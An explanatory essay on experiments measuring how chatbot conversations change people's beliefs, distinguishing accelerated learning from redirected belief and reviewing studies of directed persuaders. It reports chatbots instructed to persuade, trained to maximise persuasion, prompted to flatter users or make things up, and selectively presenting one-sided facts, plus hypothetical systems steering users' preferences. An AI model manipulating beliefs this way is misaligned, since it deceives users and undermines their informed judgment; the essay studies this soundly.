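# Telling accelerated learning from redirected belief in studies of AI persuasion

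## What is the difference between speeding up learning and redirecting belief?

AI persuasion research studies how conversations with chatbots change what people believe. In a typical experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion, let them talk with a chatbot for a few minutes, and then ask again. Opinions often change, and most of these experiments measure by how much. That measurement doesn't show where those opinions would have ended up without the conversation.

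Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering its center, and Dana, a resident, mildly opposes the plan. She rates her support at 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favor). She then discusses the plan with a chatbot for ten minutes, learns that the money will pay for more buses, and raises her rating to 50. She might have reached 50 anyway over the next few months by reading about the buses in the local paper and talking to her neighbors, in which case the chatbot only got her there sooner. Or she might have stayed at 40 for good, in which case the conversation left her with a view she would not otherwise have held. Her rating on the afternoon of the conversation fits both explanations equally well.

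### How an experiment measures a change of belief

Nobody can observe Dana's next six months both with and without the conversation, so experimenters compare groups. They recruit a few hundred people and let chance decide who will discuss the topic with the chatbot, which is called *random assignment*. The two groups therefore start out alike on average, in age and politics and in things nobody thought to measure, such as how much local news they will read next month. The people who do not have the conversation are the *comparison group* (called the "control group" in many papers). Their beliefs are used to estimate what the others would have believed without the conversation.

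The *persuasion effect* is the average belief in the AI group minus the average belief in the comparison group at a given time. Most experimenters also survey everyone before the conversation, which makes the estimate more precise and shows how much each person's belief changed. But the before-and-after change in the AI group is not the persuasion effect. If the AI group's average belief goes from 40 to 50 while the comparison group's goes from 40 to 43, perhaps because a news story broke that morning, the persuasion effect is 7 points, not 10.

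*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used this design to study conspiracy theories. In the second of its two experiments, each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing. An AI model turned the description into a single statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Then 336 people discussed the theory with a chatbot that argued against it, while 203 others talked with a chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone rated the statement again straight afterwards.

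The conversations about cats and dogs let the researchers account for regression to the mean. The researchers kept only people who had rated their theory at 50 or higher, and some of those people had probably given a higher number than they would on another day. Such people's ratings tend to drop the second time they answer, whatever happens in between. Subtracting any drop in the comparison group from the drop in the group that debated the theory leaves the part that the debate caused. This design cannot show where either group's beliefs went in the following months.

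### Two paths

Let B1(t) be a person's belief at time t after the conversation, and let B0(t), the person's *unaided path*, be the belief they would have held at time t without it. Researchers can observe only one of the two for any one person, but a randomized experiment estimates the average of B1(t) − B0(t) across the group.

*Accelerated learning* means that the conversation brings a person sooner to a belief they would have reached without it. Their belief with the conversation (B1) follows the same path as their belief without it (B0), but with a head start s of, for example, three months: B1(t) = B0(t + s). A gap between the two opens at the conversation and closes as B0 reaches the value where both settle.

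*Redirected belief* means that the conversation leaves a person with a lasting belief, better or worse, that they would not have reached on their own. In this case, B1 and B0 settle at different values.

A *temporary shift* is also possible, where B1 jumps away from B0 but later returns to it, so the person ends up with the belief they would have had anyway.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a closely related definition into a mathematical model of AI systems that change what people want. They argue that influence has to be measured against a baseline, and they use the course that the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions would have taken if the system had done nothing. Because that course is uncertain, they treat it as a range of possible paths, each with a probability, and count any departure from it as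 influence. This definition is broader than redirected belief because it also covers accelerated learning and temporary shifts, where B1 differs from B0 for a while.

Political scientists faced the same problem decades ago when they studied election campaigns. Polls in American presidential races swing widely, yet forecasters can predict the result months ahead to within a few percentage points. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, examined more than 67,000 answers from 49 polls taken during the 1988 campaign. They concluded that voters end up at "enlightened preferences", which combine what they learned during the campaign with basic cues such as ideology and party, though they said they could only show that the data fit this conclusion, not prove it. Gelman later described the two rival explanations in Washington Monthly's *A Non-Random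 Walk Down Campaign Street* (2012). In one, the campaign lets voters reach positions that the economy and their party loyalties had already determined. In the other, support follows a random walk, in which each event pushes it somewhere new and the next event starts from there. In the summer of 1988, Michael Dukakis led George Bush by ten points, but informed forecasters still expected Bush to win, and he did. They would have had no reason to expect Dukakis's lead to vanish if they had believed that support followed a random walk.

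Election researchers have a fixed date on which the path ends, election day, and an independent forecast of B0 from the fundamentals. Someone who studies Dana's view of the driving charge has neither, and has to rely on the comparison group.

### One first result, four outcomes

In a hypothetical experiment, several hundred residents of Dana's city are divided into an AI group and a comparison group, which both start at an average of 40. Just after the conversation, the AI group averages 50 and the comparison group still averages 40, so the persuasion effect is 10 points. The researchers survey both groups again six months later. The table lists four results they might find.

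| AI group | Comparison group | Gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | Accelerated learning: the comparison group has arrived at the same view |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | Redirected belief, or the comparison group has not caught up yet |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | Temporary shift: the AI group has gone back |
| 50 | 60 | −10 | Held back: the comparison group has moved past the AI group |

All four could follow the same first survey results, so an experimenter who stops on the first day cannot tell which one will occur, no matter how large the sample is.

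A second survey helps only if researchers look at both groups' averages, not just the gap between them. The gap is zero whether both groups average 50 or both average 40. *Persistence*, the share of the first persuasion effect that remains at a later survey, is therefore also zero in both cases, even though people kept what they had learned in one case and lost it in the other. The developmental psychologist Drew Bailey made a similar complaint about research on schooling. He told Education Week (2016) that people who look only at the difference between two groups miss whether the treated group is getting worse or the comparison group is catching up.

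Education researchers have argued about this for years, because the benefits of preschool programs often shrink after the program ends. Some prefer to call this "catch-up", because the children in the program have not forgotten their letters and the other children have learned them too. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026), writing in the magazine Education Next, reply that the friendlier word hides the main point. The comparison children show what would have happened to the treated children without the program, so once they catch up, the treated children have only the skills they would have had anyway. This corresponds to the 50 and 50 result for beliefs. The 40 and 40 result corresponds to a finding from John Protzko's 2015 analysis of programs that raised children's IQ scores, which Bailey and colleagues also describe. After those programs ended, the treated children's scores fell, and the comparison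 children's scores did not rise.

The result of 50 and 40 is the hardest to interpret because the comparison group may stay at 40 for good or reach 50 in another six months. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) offers some outside evidence on which is more likely. It analyzed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that put the same questions to the same people three times, about two years apart. If changes of opinion last, a person's third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If answers only fluctuate around a fixed baseline, the first and second should predict the third equally well. The fixed baseline fitted better in 71 percent of 536 comparisons and lasting change in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive.

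On questions like these, B0 is nearly flat, with some noise. A chatbot has little future movement to speed up, so a gap that remains after six months is more likely to reflect redirected belief than slow catching up. That inference has limits. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 survey items in five countries, found that personal change is common but generally small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to studies with longer-running data in which attitudes shift after major life transitions. Most residents also probably have no settled opinion about a new driving charge, unlike gender roles or free speech, so their views may change more without a chatbot.

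In the last row of the table, the chatbot brought the AI group to 50 early, but the group stopped there, while the comparison group passed through 50 on its way to 60. If the AI group never moves on, the two groups have settled at different values, and the case counts as redirected belief even though it began as a head start. Carroll and colleagues describe how something similar could happen to a man they call Charlie, who talks with a therapy chatbot that its developers trained on his current preferences. Charlie starts out attached to some unhealthy ways of thinking that he was bound to question later. The chatbot encourages them because he approved of them at the start.

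These numbers are all averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose that at six months half of the AI group is at 70 and the other half is at 30, while everyone in the comparison group is at 50. Both groups average 50, so this would count as accelerated learning in the table, but nobody in the AI group holds the belief they would have held without the conversation.

In an experiment described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot tried to push people toward a negative belief, and some participants saw on-screen warnings about its manipulative tactics. Those participants moved an average of 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 0 to 100 scale. The standard deviation of their changes, which measures how widely they spread around the average, was 22.6 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 44 percent of these people would have moved away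 from the goal. Some of the spread must be noise, since people rarely give the same number twice, but it is hard to say how much. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the chatbot's average effect, but it does not show which individuals the chatbot moved or in which direction.

### Three meanings of "unaided"

Dana's unaided path is the course her belief takes without the conversation. That course depends on what she does instead, and there are at least three possibilities, each giving a different B0.

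She may do nothing special and go to work, see the occasional headline, and hear her brother-in-law complain about the charge at dinner. Researchers can measure this ordinary life with a comparison group whose members talk with a chatbot about cats and dogs and then go home.

She may also put the same effort into other sources. Someone who asks a chatbot about a driving charge might have used a search engine if she had no chatbot. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this alternative with 1,147 people in the United Kingdom. Participants researched two political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and left two other topics alone. Compared with the topics they left alone, they came to believe true statements more and false statements less on the topics they researched. The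 gain was practically the same with either tool, and chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, against about 20 for searchers. The chatbot therefore changed beliefs compared with no research, but only saved a little time compared with a search engine.

The third possibility is careful reflection under good conditions, which hardly anyone gives to a local traffic plan. A *deliberative poll* tries to create those conditions. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. According to Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. These changes can be large. At a 2011 event in South Korea,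 the share of participants who wanted to continue humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent. If such figures are a fair guide, careful reflection can lead people to very different beliefs from those they would reach in ordinary life.

Researchers may start from one meaning of natural preference change and end up measuring another. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures how far the software that picks items for a person's feed pulls their tastes away from their natural development. Ideally, "natural" would describe how preferences develop in a user who can see and process all the available content and has full control over that development. No such user exists to supply data, so the simulations used one whose feed contained random items. The ideal is close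 to careful reflection, while the substitute is closer to ordinary life without the recommender's influence.

The same conversation can get different verdicts under different meanings. Suppose Dana reaches 50 after talking with the chatbot and stays there. If she had gone about her ordinary life instead, she would have remained at 40, so the chatbot redirected her belief. If she had put the same effort into search engines and newspapers, she would have reached 50 within a week, so the chatbot accelerated her learning. If she had spent a weekend in balanced briefings and discussion, she would have settled at 65, so by that standard the chatbot left her short of the belief she would have reached on reflection.

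Researchers and commentators on campaigns disagree about B0, here what voters would do with less help. Gelman and King give the news media an important role because the media convey the information from which voters form their enlightened preferences. A later article on LSE USAPP, a London School of Economics blog about American politics, argues that most voters can and will arrive at the fundamentals on their own, and that the real question is whether a campaign makes them deviate.

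### Why redirection is not the same as harm

Redirecting a belief can be a good outcome, as it can be with conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which ordinary corrections of such beliefs have modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among the most committed believers. Without help, a committed believer will probably keep roughly the same view. If a chatbot supplies good evidence and that person permanently gives up a false theory, the chatbot has redirected their belief, and they have learned a truth that they might never have found.

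Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite case. An AI system can show a man named Bob content that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, a change he would reject beforehand and welcome afterwards. They point out that the same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence seems desirable. The shape of the two paths therefore does not settle whether the change is good. They also warn that the path a person would have taken without the AI is not guaranteed to be "perfect", and that a system designed to respect that path cannot improve on it, which is what people hope for when they use tutoring programs and therapy chatbots.

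*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) makes a practical version of this argument: if developers reward models for leaving users' views unchanged, the models may end up preventing people from changing their minds even when they want to. Judging influence requires a separate standard. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is one attempt to provide it, using deliberative polls as the benchmark.

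Accelerated learning can also do harm. If a false rumor about the driving charge is spreading through Dana's neighborhood and she would have believed it by spring, a chatbot that repeats it in January only makes her believe it sooner, but she is wrong for those extra months. Timing matters even when the belief is true. Suppose the city holds a referendum on the charge two months after the experiment, when the AI group averages 50 and the comparison group is still at 42. Six months after the experiment, both groups average 50, but the vote took place when they still differed.

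## What do experiments with chatbots told to persuade show?

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with *directed persuaders*, chatbots instructed to argue for a position the experimenter has chosen. A directed persuader might be told to persuade Dana to support the driving charge, whatever its merits. These experiments show that chatbots can shift political opinions in about ten minutes of conversation, mainly by making many factual claims. It doesn't follow that the people who changed their minds learned something, and experiments in which two chatbots argue for opposite sides help to show why.

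### How far directed persuaders move people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. In the AI group, the model was told to persuade the participant of a particular stance. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

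The average persuasion effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by almost 3 points more. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training could move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had disagreed with the stance at the start by 26.1 points.

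Skilled humans are less persuasive than AI, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned bonuses that depended on how persuasive they were. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points. None of the 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' effects was higher than the AI average.

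In a further experiment, the same team measured real donations. Participants talked with either an AI or a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

Elections offer a harder test, because voters have usually heard a lot about the candidates already. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant to talk with a chatbot that promoted one of two rival candidates. Participants then placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other). In the United States, participants who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Donald Trump than those who talked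 with the pro-Harris chatbot. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada, between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 points in Poland, between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

These gaps measure the distance between two groups that chatbots had moved in opposite directions, so they are not persuasion effects in the sense used so far. The election experiments had no control group. In Canada, each chatbot moved its group about 5 points from the group's starting point, which adds up to the gap of 10.

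Nature also published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In one reply, the researchers suggest that the American effect may have been smaller because participants had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. They have not tested this explanation.

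All of these effects shrank with time. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they talked with GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 percent of the initial effect remained. Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the effect remained among American voters after more than a month. The longest follow-up was in the contest with human persuaders, where 2,782 participants rated the same issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. As with the preschool programs, a shrinking gap could mean that the AI group drifted back or that the comparison group caught up.

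### Why chatbots persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues designed the Science experiments to find out what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. The two versions had different *post-training*, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

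The researchers then tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely downloadable models. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the effect of one of those models, which was small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with that of the older GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

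The effect also depended on the instructions. The plainest prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced an effect of 8.3 points, and a prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than the plain prompt: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

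Tailoring arguments to each person's profile, a common worry about chatbots, contributed little to persuasion. Information about the participant added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to ignore what their partner thought and make a generic case, and these chatbots were not detectably less persuasive.

The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for much more, explaining 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions in the Science experiments. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. These are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned models and prompts but not the number of claims.

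Two other experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. Lin and colleagues instructed some of their chatbots to avoid facts. With those chatbots, the gap between the opposed groups fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. But the prompt also banned rational argument and critical thinking, and a referee described it as "extremely lobotomizing". One of these chatbots compared Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. The experiment shows that a chatbot without facts or reasons persuades poorly, but it can't separate the effect of removing facts from the effect of removing reasons.

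In the other experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without these limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. By then the debaters had also spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, although this had not significantly improved their results. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any difference in persuasion between humans and AI.

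### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Overall, 81 percent of the claims in the Science experiments were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the prompt stressed facts and evidence, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. In the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions.

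The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, the models made false claims because they were pressed for more and more facts and ran short of good ones.

The chatbots' accuracy also differed depending on which candidate they promoted. Lin and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to rate their chatbots' claims from 0 to 100. The chatbot promoting Trump scored 22.5 points lower than the one promoting Harris, even though the researchers told both to base their case on facts. Twelve other models produced the same imbalance when the researchers had them write opening replies to the participants. With the standard prompt, claims for the more right-wing candidate also scored about 2 points lower in Canada and about 6 points lower in Poland.

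To test whether the fact-checker leaned left, the researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to a panel with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The panel's average judgment agreed with every verdict. Vargiu and Nai (2025) also highlight the lower accuracy of chatbots that support right-wing positions in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study. They warn that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

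Participants could not filter out the errors. In the contest with human persuaders, whether participants thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

### Being moved by facts is not the same as learning

People persuaded by a chatbot's factual claims would often say they had learned something, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether they did. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. But the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

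It is also unclear how the claims persuade people. The researchers offer three possible explanations but cannot tell them apart with their data. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. If so, they could be persuaded without remembering or even understanding any of the claims.

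Even if every claim is true and the listener understands them all, she can still end up further from the view that the full set of facts would support. Suppose Dana doesn't know ten relevant facts about the driving charge. Six favor the charge, such as the money for buses, and four count against it, such as the cost to night-shift workers who have no bus to take. Each favorable fact raises her rating by 3 points, and each unfavorable one lowers it by 3. She starts at 40, so learning all ten would bring her to 46.

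A chatbot that argues for the charge tells her the six favorable facts, and her rating rises to 58. The first two facts raise it to 46, and the remaining four take it past that. A chatbot that argues against the charge tells her the four unfavorable facts, and her rating drops to 28, although all ten facts together would have raised it. A fact-checker would find no errors in what either chatbot said.

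Lin and colleagues ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. They assigned 193 people with moderate views to a chatbot that argued for either a yes or a no vote. Across the whole experiment, the chatbots' claims had a median accuracy score of 90 out of 100, with no detectable difference between the two sides. Yet the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart, so at least one group's average view must have differed from the one balanced information would have led these people to.

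Accuracy scores can miss this kind of one-sidedness because they don't measure what a chatbot leaves out. In the American election experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot described a proposed tax on the unrealized gains of very wealthy households. The fact-checker gave the passage 95 out of 100 but noted that it dwelt on the tax's drawbacks in a way that favored Trump's policies.

If Dana knows she is hearing from an advocate, she can correct for some of this by asking herself what the other side would say. The American participants had less reason to do so, because the researchers told them that the AI was neutral and explained only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade them. The study's description of its methods contradicts Nature Asia's report that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

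In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a Science commentary on this research, Argyle (2025) points out that the democratic ideal of persuasion by the better argument only works if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A directed persuader gives them one position, and whether that redirects their belief depends on what else they hear. If Dana then reads about the night-shift workers and the other three drawbacks in the local paper, she comes back down from 58 to 46, and the chatbot has caused only a temporary shift. If she feels well informed and stops reading, she may stay at 58.

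### What opposed chatbots can prove

Researchers can learn something about redirected belief from opposed chatbots even when nobody knows where people would have ended up unaided. Suppose they randomly assign residents of Dana's city to a chatbot that argues for the charge or to one that argues against it. Call the average ratings of the two groups y+ and y−. Because the assignment was random, both groups would have reached the same average unaided, apart from random variation. Call that average u.

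The distance from y+ to y− cannot be greater than the distance from y+ to u plus the distance from u to y−, since a detour through u is never shorter than the direct route. In symbols:

|y+ − u| + |y− − u| ≥ |y+ − y−|

If the groups average 62 and 48, they are 14 points apart, so whatever u is, their distances from u add up to at least 14 and average at least 7. If u is 55, each group is 7 points away. If u is 48, one group is 14 points away and the other is where it would have been anyway. If u is 70, the distances are 8 and 22, which add up to 30.

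Researchers cannot tell from the bound which group the chatbots led away from its unaided endpoint. They need a comparison group for that. Equal averages also do not rule out redirection. If both groups average 55, people in both might still have ended at 45 without the chatbots, perhaps because both chatbots mentioned the same striking fact.

The bound may be too low for individuals. Some members of a group may end up higher than they would have unaided and others lower, and these differences cancel out in the group's average. If the groups are the same size, people end up on average at least 7 points from where they would have been, and possibly much further.

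The table applies the bound to the gaps that Lin and colleagues measured straight after the conversations.

| Experiment | Gap between opposed groups | Minimum average distance from u |
|---|---|---|
| United States, presidential election | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Canada, federal election | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Poland, presidential election | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Massachusetts, ballot measure (moderates) | 22.7 | 11.4 |

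These numbers don't yet show redirected belief, because the gaps may close later. If the residents now averaging 62 and those averaging 48 would both have eventually averaged 62 unaided, the first group has only reached that level sooner, and the second may still reach it. Only a gap that remains once opinions have settled shows redirection.

The researchers surveyed only the American voters again, and 1,936 of the 2,306 responded. The bound requires the gap between the two groups at that point, which had shrunk to 26 percent of its original size, or about three quarters of a point, and was too small to distinguish from zero. Even if the gap was real, the bound would be less than half a point. The figure of "slightly more than a third" does not measure this gap, because it comes from a calculation that uses each person's first change of opinion to predict their later change.

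One American result held up somewhat better. At the follow-up, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot. The bound on that gap is 1.5 percentage points. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, the result was borderline after they corrected for the number of tests, and they found no such difference in votes for Trump. The result is weak evidence of redirection, and the follow-up came only a little over a month after the conversations.

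The Canadian and Polish gaps were more than three times as large as the American one. Nobody knows whether a quarter of each gap lasted, but if it did, the remaining gap would be about 2.5 points and the bound a little over 1 point.

In Massachusetts, some participants with strong views talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs instead, and comparing the others with them showed that the chatbots on both sides moved people that day. Strong opponents of legalization who heard the case for it ended up about 15 points more favorable than the strong opponents who talked about pets. Strong supporters who heard the case against it ended up 5.6 points less favorable than their comparison group. The researchers did not do a later survey, so it is unclear whether these shifts lasted.

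The best evidence that a chatbot told to persuade can have a lasting effect is the 1.9-point difference that Hackenburg and colleagues found five to ten months later, compared with people who had talked about something non-political. This evidence does not depend on the bound. Most political opinions change little on their own, so the chatbot more likely redirected beliefs slightly than sped up a change that the comparison group would slowly have made anyway. However, the follow-up was not part of the original plan, and the plausible range for the effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points.

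### Directed persuaders and default assistants

All the persuasive chatbots in these experiments had instructions to take a side. In the American election study, the model's prompt included an instruction in capital letters to always pursue its two goals of shifting the person's preference and changing how likely they were to vote. A *default assistant*, a chatbot with no instruction to persuade, might still influence people, but these experiments do not show by how much or in which direction.

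Even the chatbots' style came partly from their instructions. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* and later wrote the commentary in Nature, asked whether the chatbots were polite and factual simply because they had followed their prompts. The AI that beat the debaters also had instructions to provide information, because earlier work had found that approach the most effective. The experiments show that a barrage of one-sided claims is persuasive, but not that a chatbot would produce one unprompted.

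The setting was also unusual. Participants were paid, and in the contest with debaters they typically spent 14 minutes on a subject that someone else had picked. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. In ordinary life, people can ignore a political message or close the window. But they may also return to the same chatbot hundreds of times, and none of these experiments tested the effects of repeated conversations over months.

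A default assistant could easily make as many claims as a chatbot told to persuade, but it might choose different ones. Asked about the driving charge, it might mention both the new buses and the night-shift workers. An experiment in which the chatbot was told to argue for one side cannot show what Dana would believe after reading that answer.

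## What should stand in for "unaided" in the comparison group?

The size of a persuasion effect depends partly on what the comparison group does. In the contest with elite debaters, the same AI conversations moved opinions 12.9 points more than a non-political chat did, but only 4.6 points more than the debaters did. To estimate where people would have ended up "unaided", researchers therefore have to decide what the unaided people should be doing.

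### What each comparison group isolates

Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels out the effects of anything both groups did and leaves the effects of anything only the AI group did. The table applies this to five common comparison groups.

| The comparison group... | Both groups... | The persuasion effect still includes... |
|---|---|---|
| chats about an unrelated topic | use a chatbot and answer the same questions twice | thinking about the issue, new information and the conversation itself |
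| states its own view, aloud or in writing | think about the issue | new information and the conversation |
| reads a fact sheet | think about the issue and receive information | the back-and-forth, plus any facts missing from the sheet |
| searches the internet | look for information on the issue | the difference between the chatbot's answers and what people find for themselves |
| talks with another person | discuss the issue | whatever the AI does differently from that person |

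Suppose residents of Dana's city start at an average of 40, and talking with a chatbot about the driving charge brings them to 50. An unrelated chat would have left them at 40. Writing down their own thoughts would have brought them to 42, a fact sheet to 47, and a search engine to 49. The chatbot's persuasion effect is then 10 points compared with an unrelated chat, 8 compared with writing, 3 compared with the fact sheet, and 1 compared with search.

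An unrelated chat stands in for ordinary life, and search stands in for putting the same effort into other sources. Stating one's own view falls somewhere between ordinary life and the careful reflection that deliberative polls aim for, because it prompts people to think about the issue without giving them new information.

No single comparison group suits everyone who uses a chatbot. Some people who ask one about the driving charge would otherwise have searched for the answer, and others would never have looked. If the two groups are the same size and respond alike, the average effect of using the chatbot in this example is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 points.

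### Chatbots against search engines

The British experiment by Luettgau and colleagues is the closest direct test of a chatbot against people's own research. It covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. For each topic, the researchers prepared eight true statements, taken from reports by think tanks of varying political orientation, and eight false ones. One true statement was that 80,000 more Europeans left the UK than arrived in 2023, and one false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years.

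In the main trial, the 1,147 participants rated their agreement with the statements on a seven-point scale before and after researching two of the topics. Each person was randomly assigned the two topics and either a search engine or a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model.

The two topics that each person did not research show what happens to beliefs without research, including any effect of seeing the same statements twice. Beliefs improved more with research, and by almost the same amount with either tool. The estimated difference between the two groups' gains was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. These numbers come from a statistical model and are not points on the seven-point scale. Chatbot users finished just under two minutes sooner, cutting the time by about a tenth.

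The experiment could detect a saving of two minutes, but not whether a chatbot leads people to learn something months earlier, because it made everyone do research. The search group was given a topic and was instructed and paid to research it. Outside the experiment, Dana might not look up the driving charge until spring, if ever, but she could ask a chatbot in January if she finds it easier to use.

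Luettgau and colleagues also measured political opinions, using five progressive and five conservative statements per topic, such as whether prisons should rehabilitate offenders or punish them. Researching a topic moved people's views in a progressive direction, by a similar amount whether they used the chatbot or search. If the researchers had compared the chatbot only with an unrelated chat, they would probably have reported that it pushed people to the left. The comparison with search suggests that most of the movement came from researching the topic, not from using the chatbot to do it.

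That doesn't settle whether the research redirected anyone's beliefs. People who would eventually have looked into the topic anyway may only have reached a more progressive view sooner. If the change lasted in people who would never have looked into it, the research redirected their views. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists long-term effects among the questions for future research.

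A follow-up trial with the remaining 1,711 participants varied the chatbot's instructions. Everyone used GPT-4o, and the comparison group used it with the default prompt. A "sycophantic" version was given the participant's opinions and told to flatter and agree with the participant. A "persuasive" version was told to argue for one of two opposing sets of opinions, chosen at random. Neither changed how much people learned compared with the default version.

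This result is compatible with the large effects of directed persuaders. The persuasive prompt allowed only true information and logical arguments, and the main outcome was belief in factual statements. A persuader can change someone's opinion of a policy without changing those beliefs. The chatbot also argued for a randomly chosen side, so movements in opposite directions cancel out in the average unless researchers score each person's movement toward that side.

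### Why "no difference" does not mean "equal"

The title of Luettgau and colleagues' paper states that conversational AI increases political knowledge "as effectively as" internet search. That is a stronger claim than saying the study found no difference. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero. If the data would not be surprising, the two groups may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

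*Equivalence testing* is the standard way to show that two groups are practically the same. Researchers first decide how large a difference they would ignore, ideally before they see the data. They then calculate the range of differences that fit the data and declare the groups equivalent only if that whole range lies within the limits they set.

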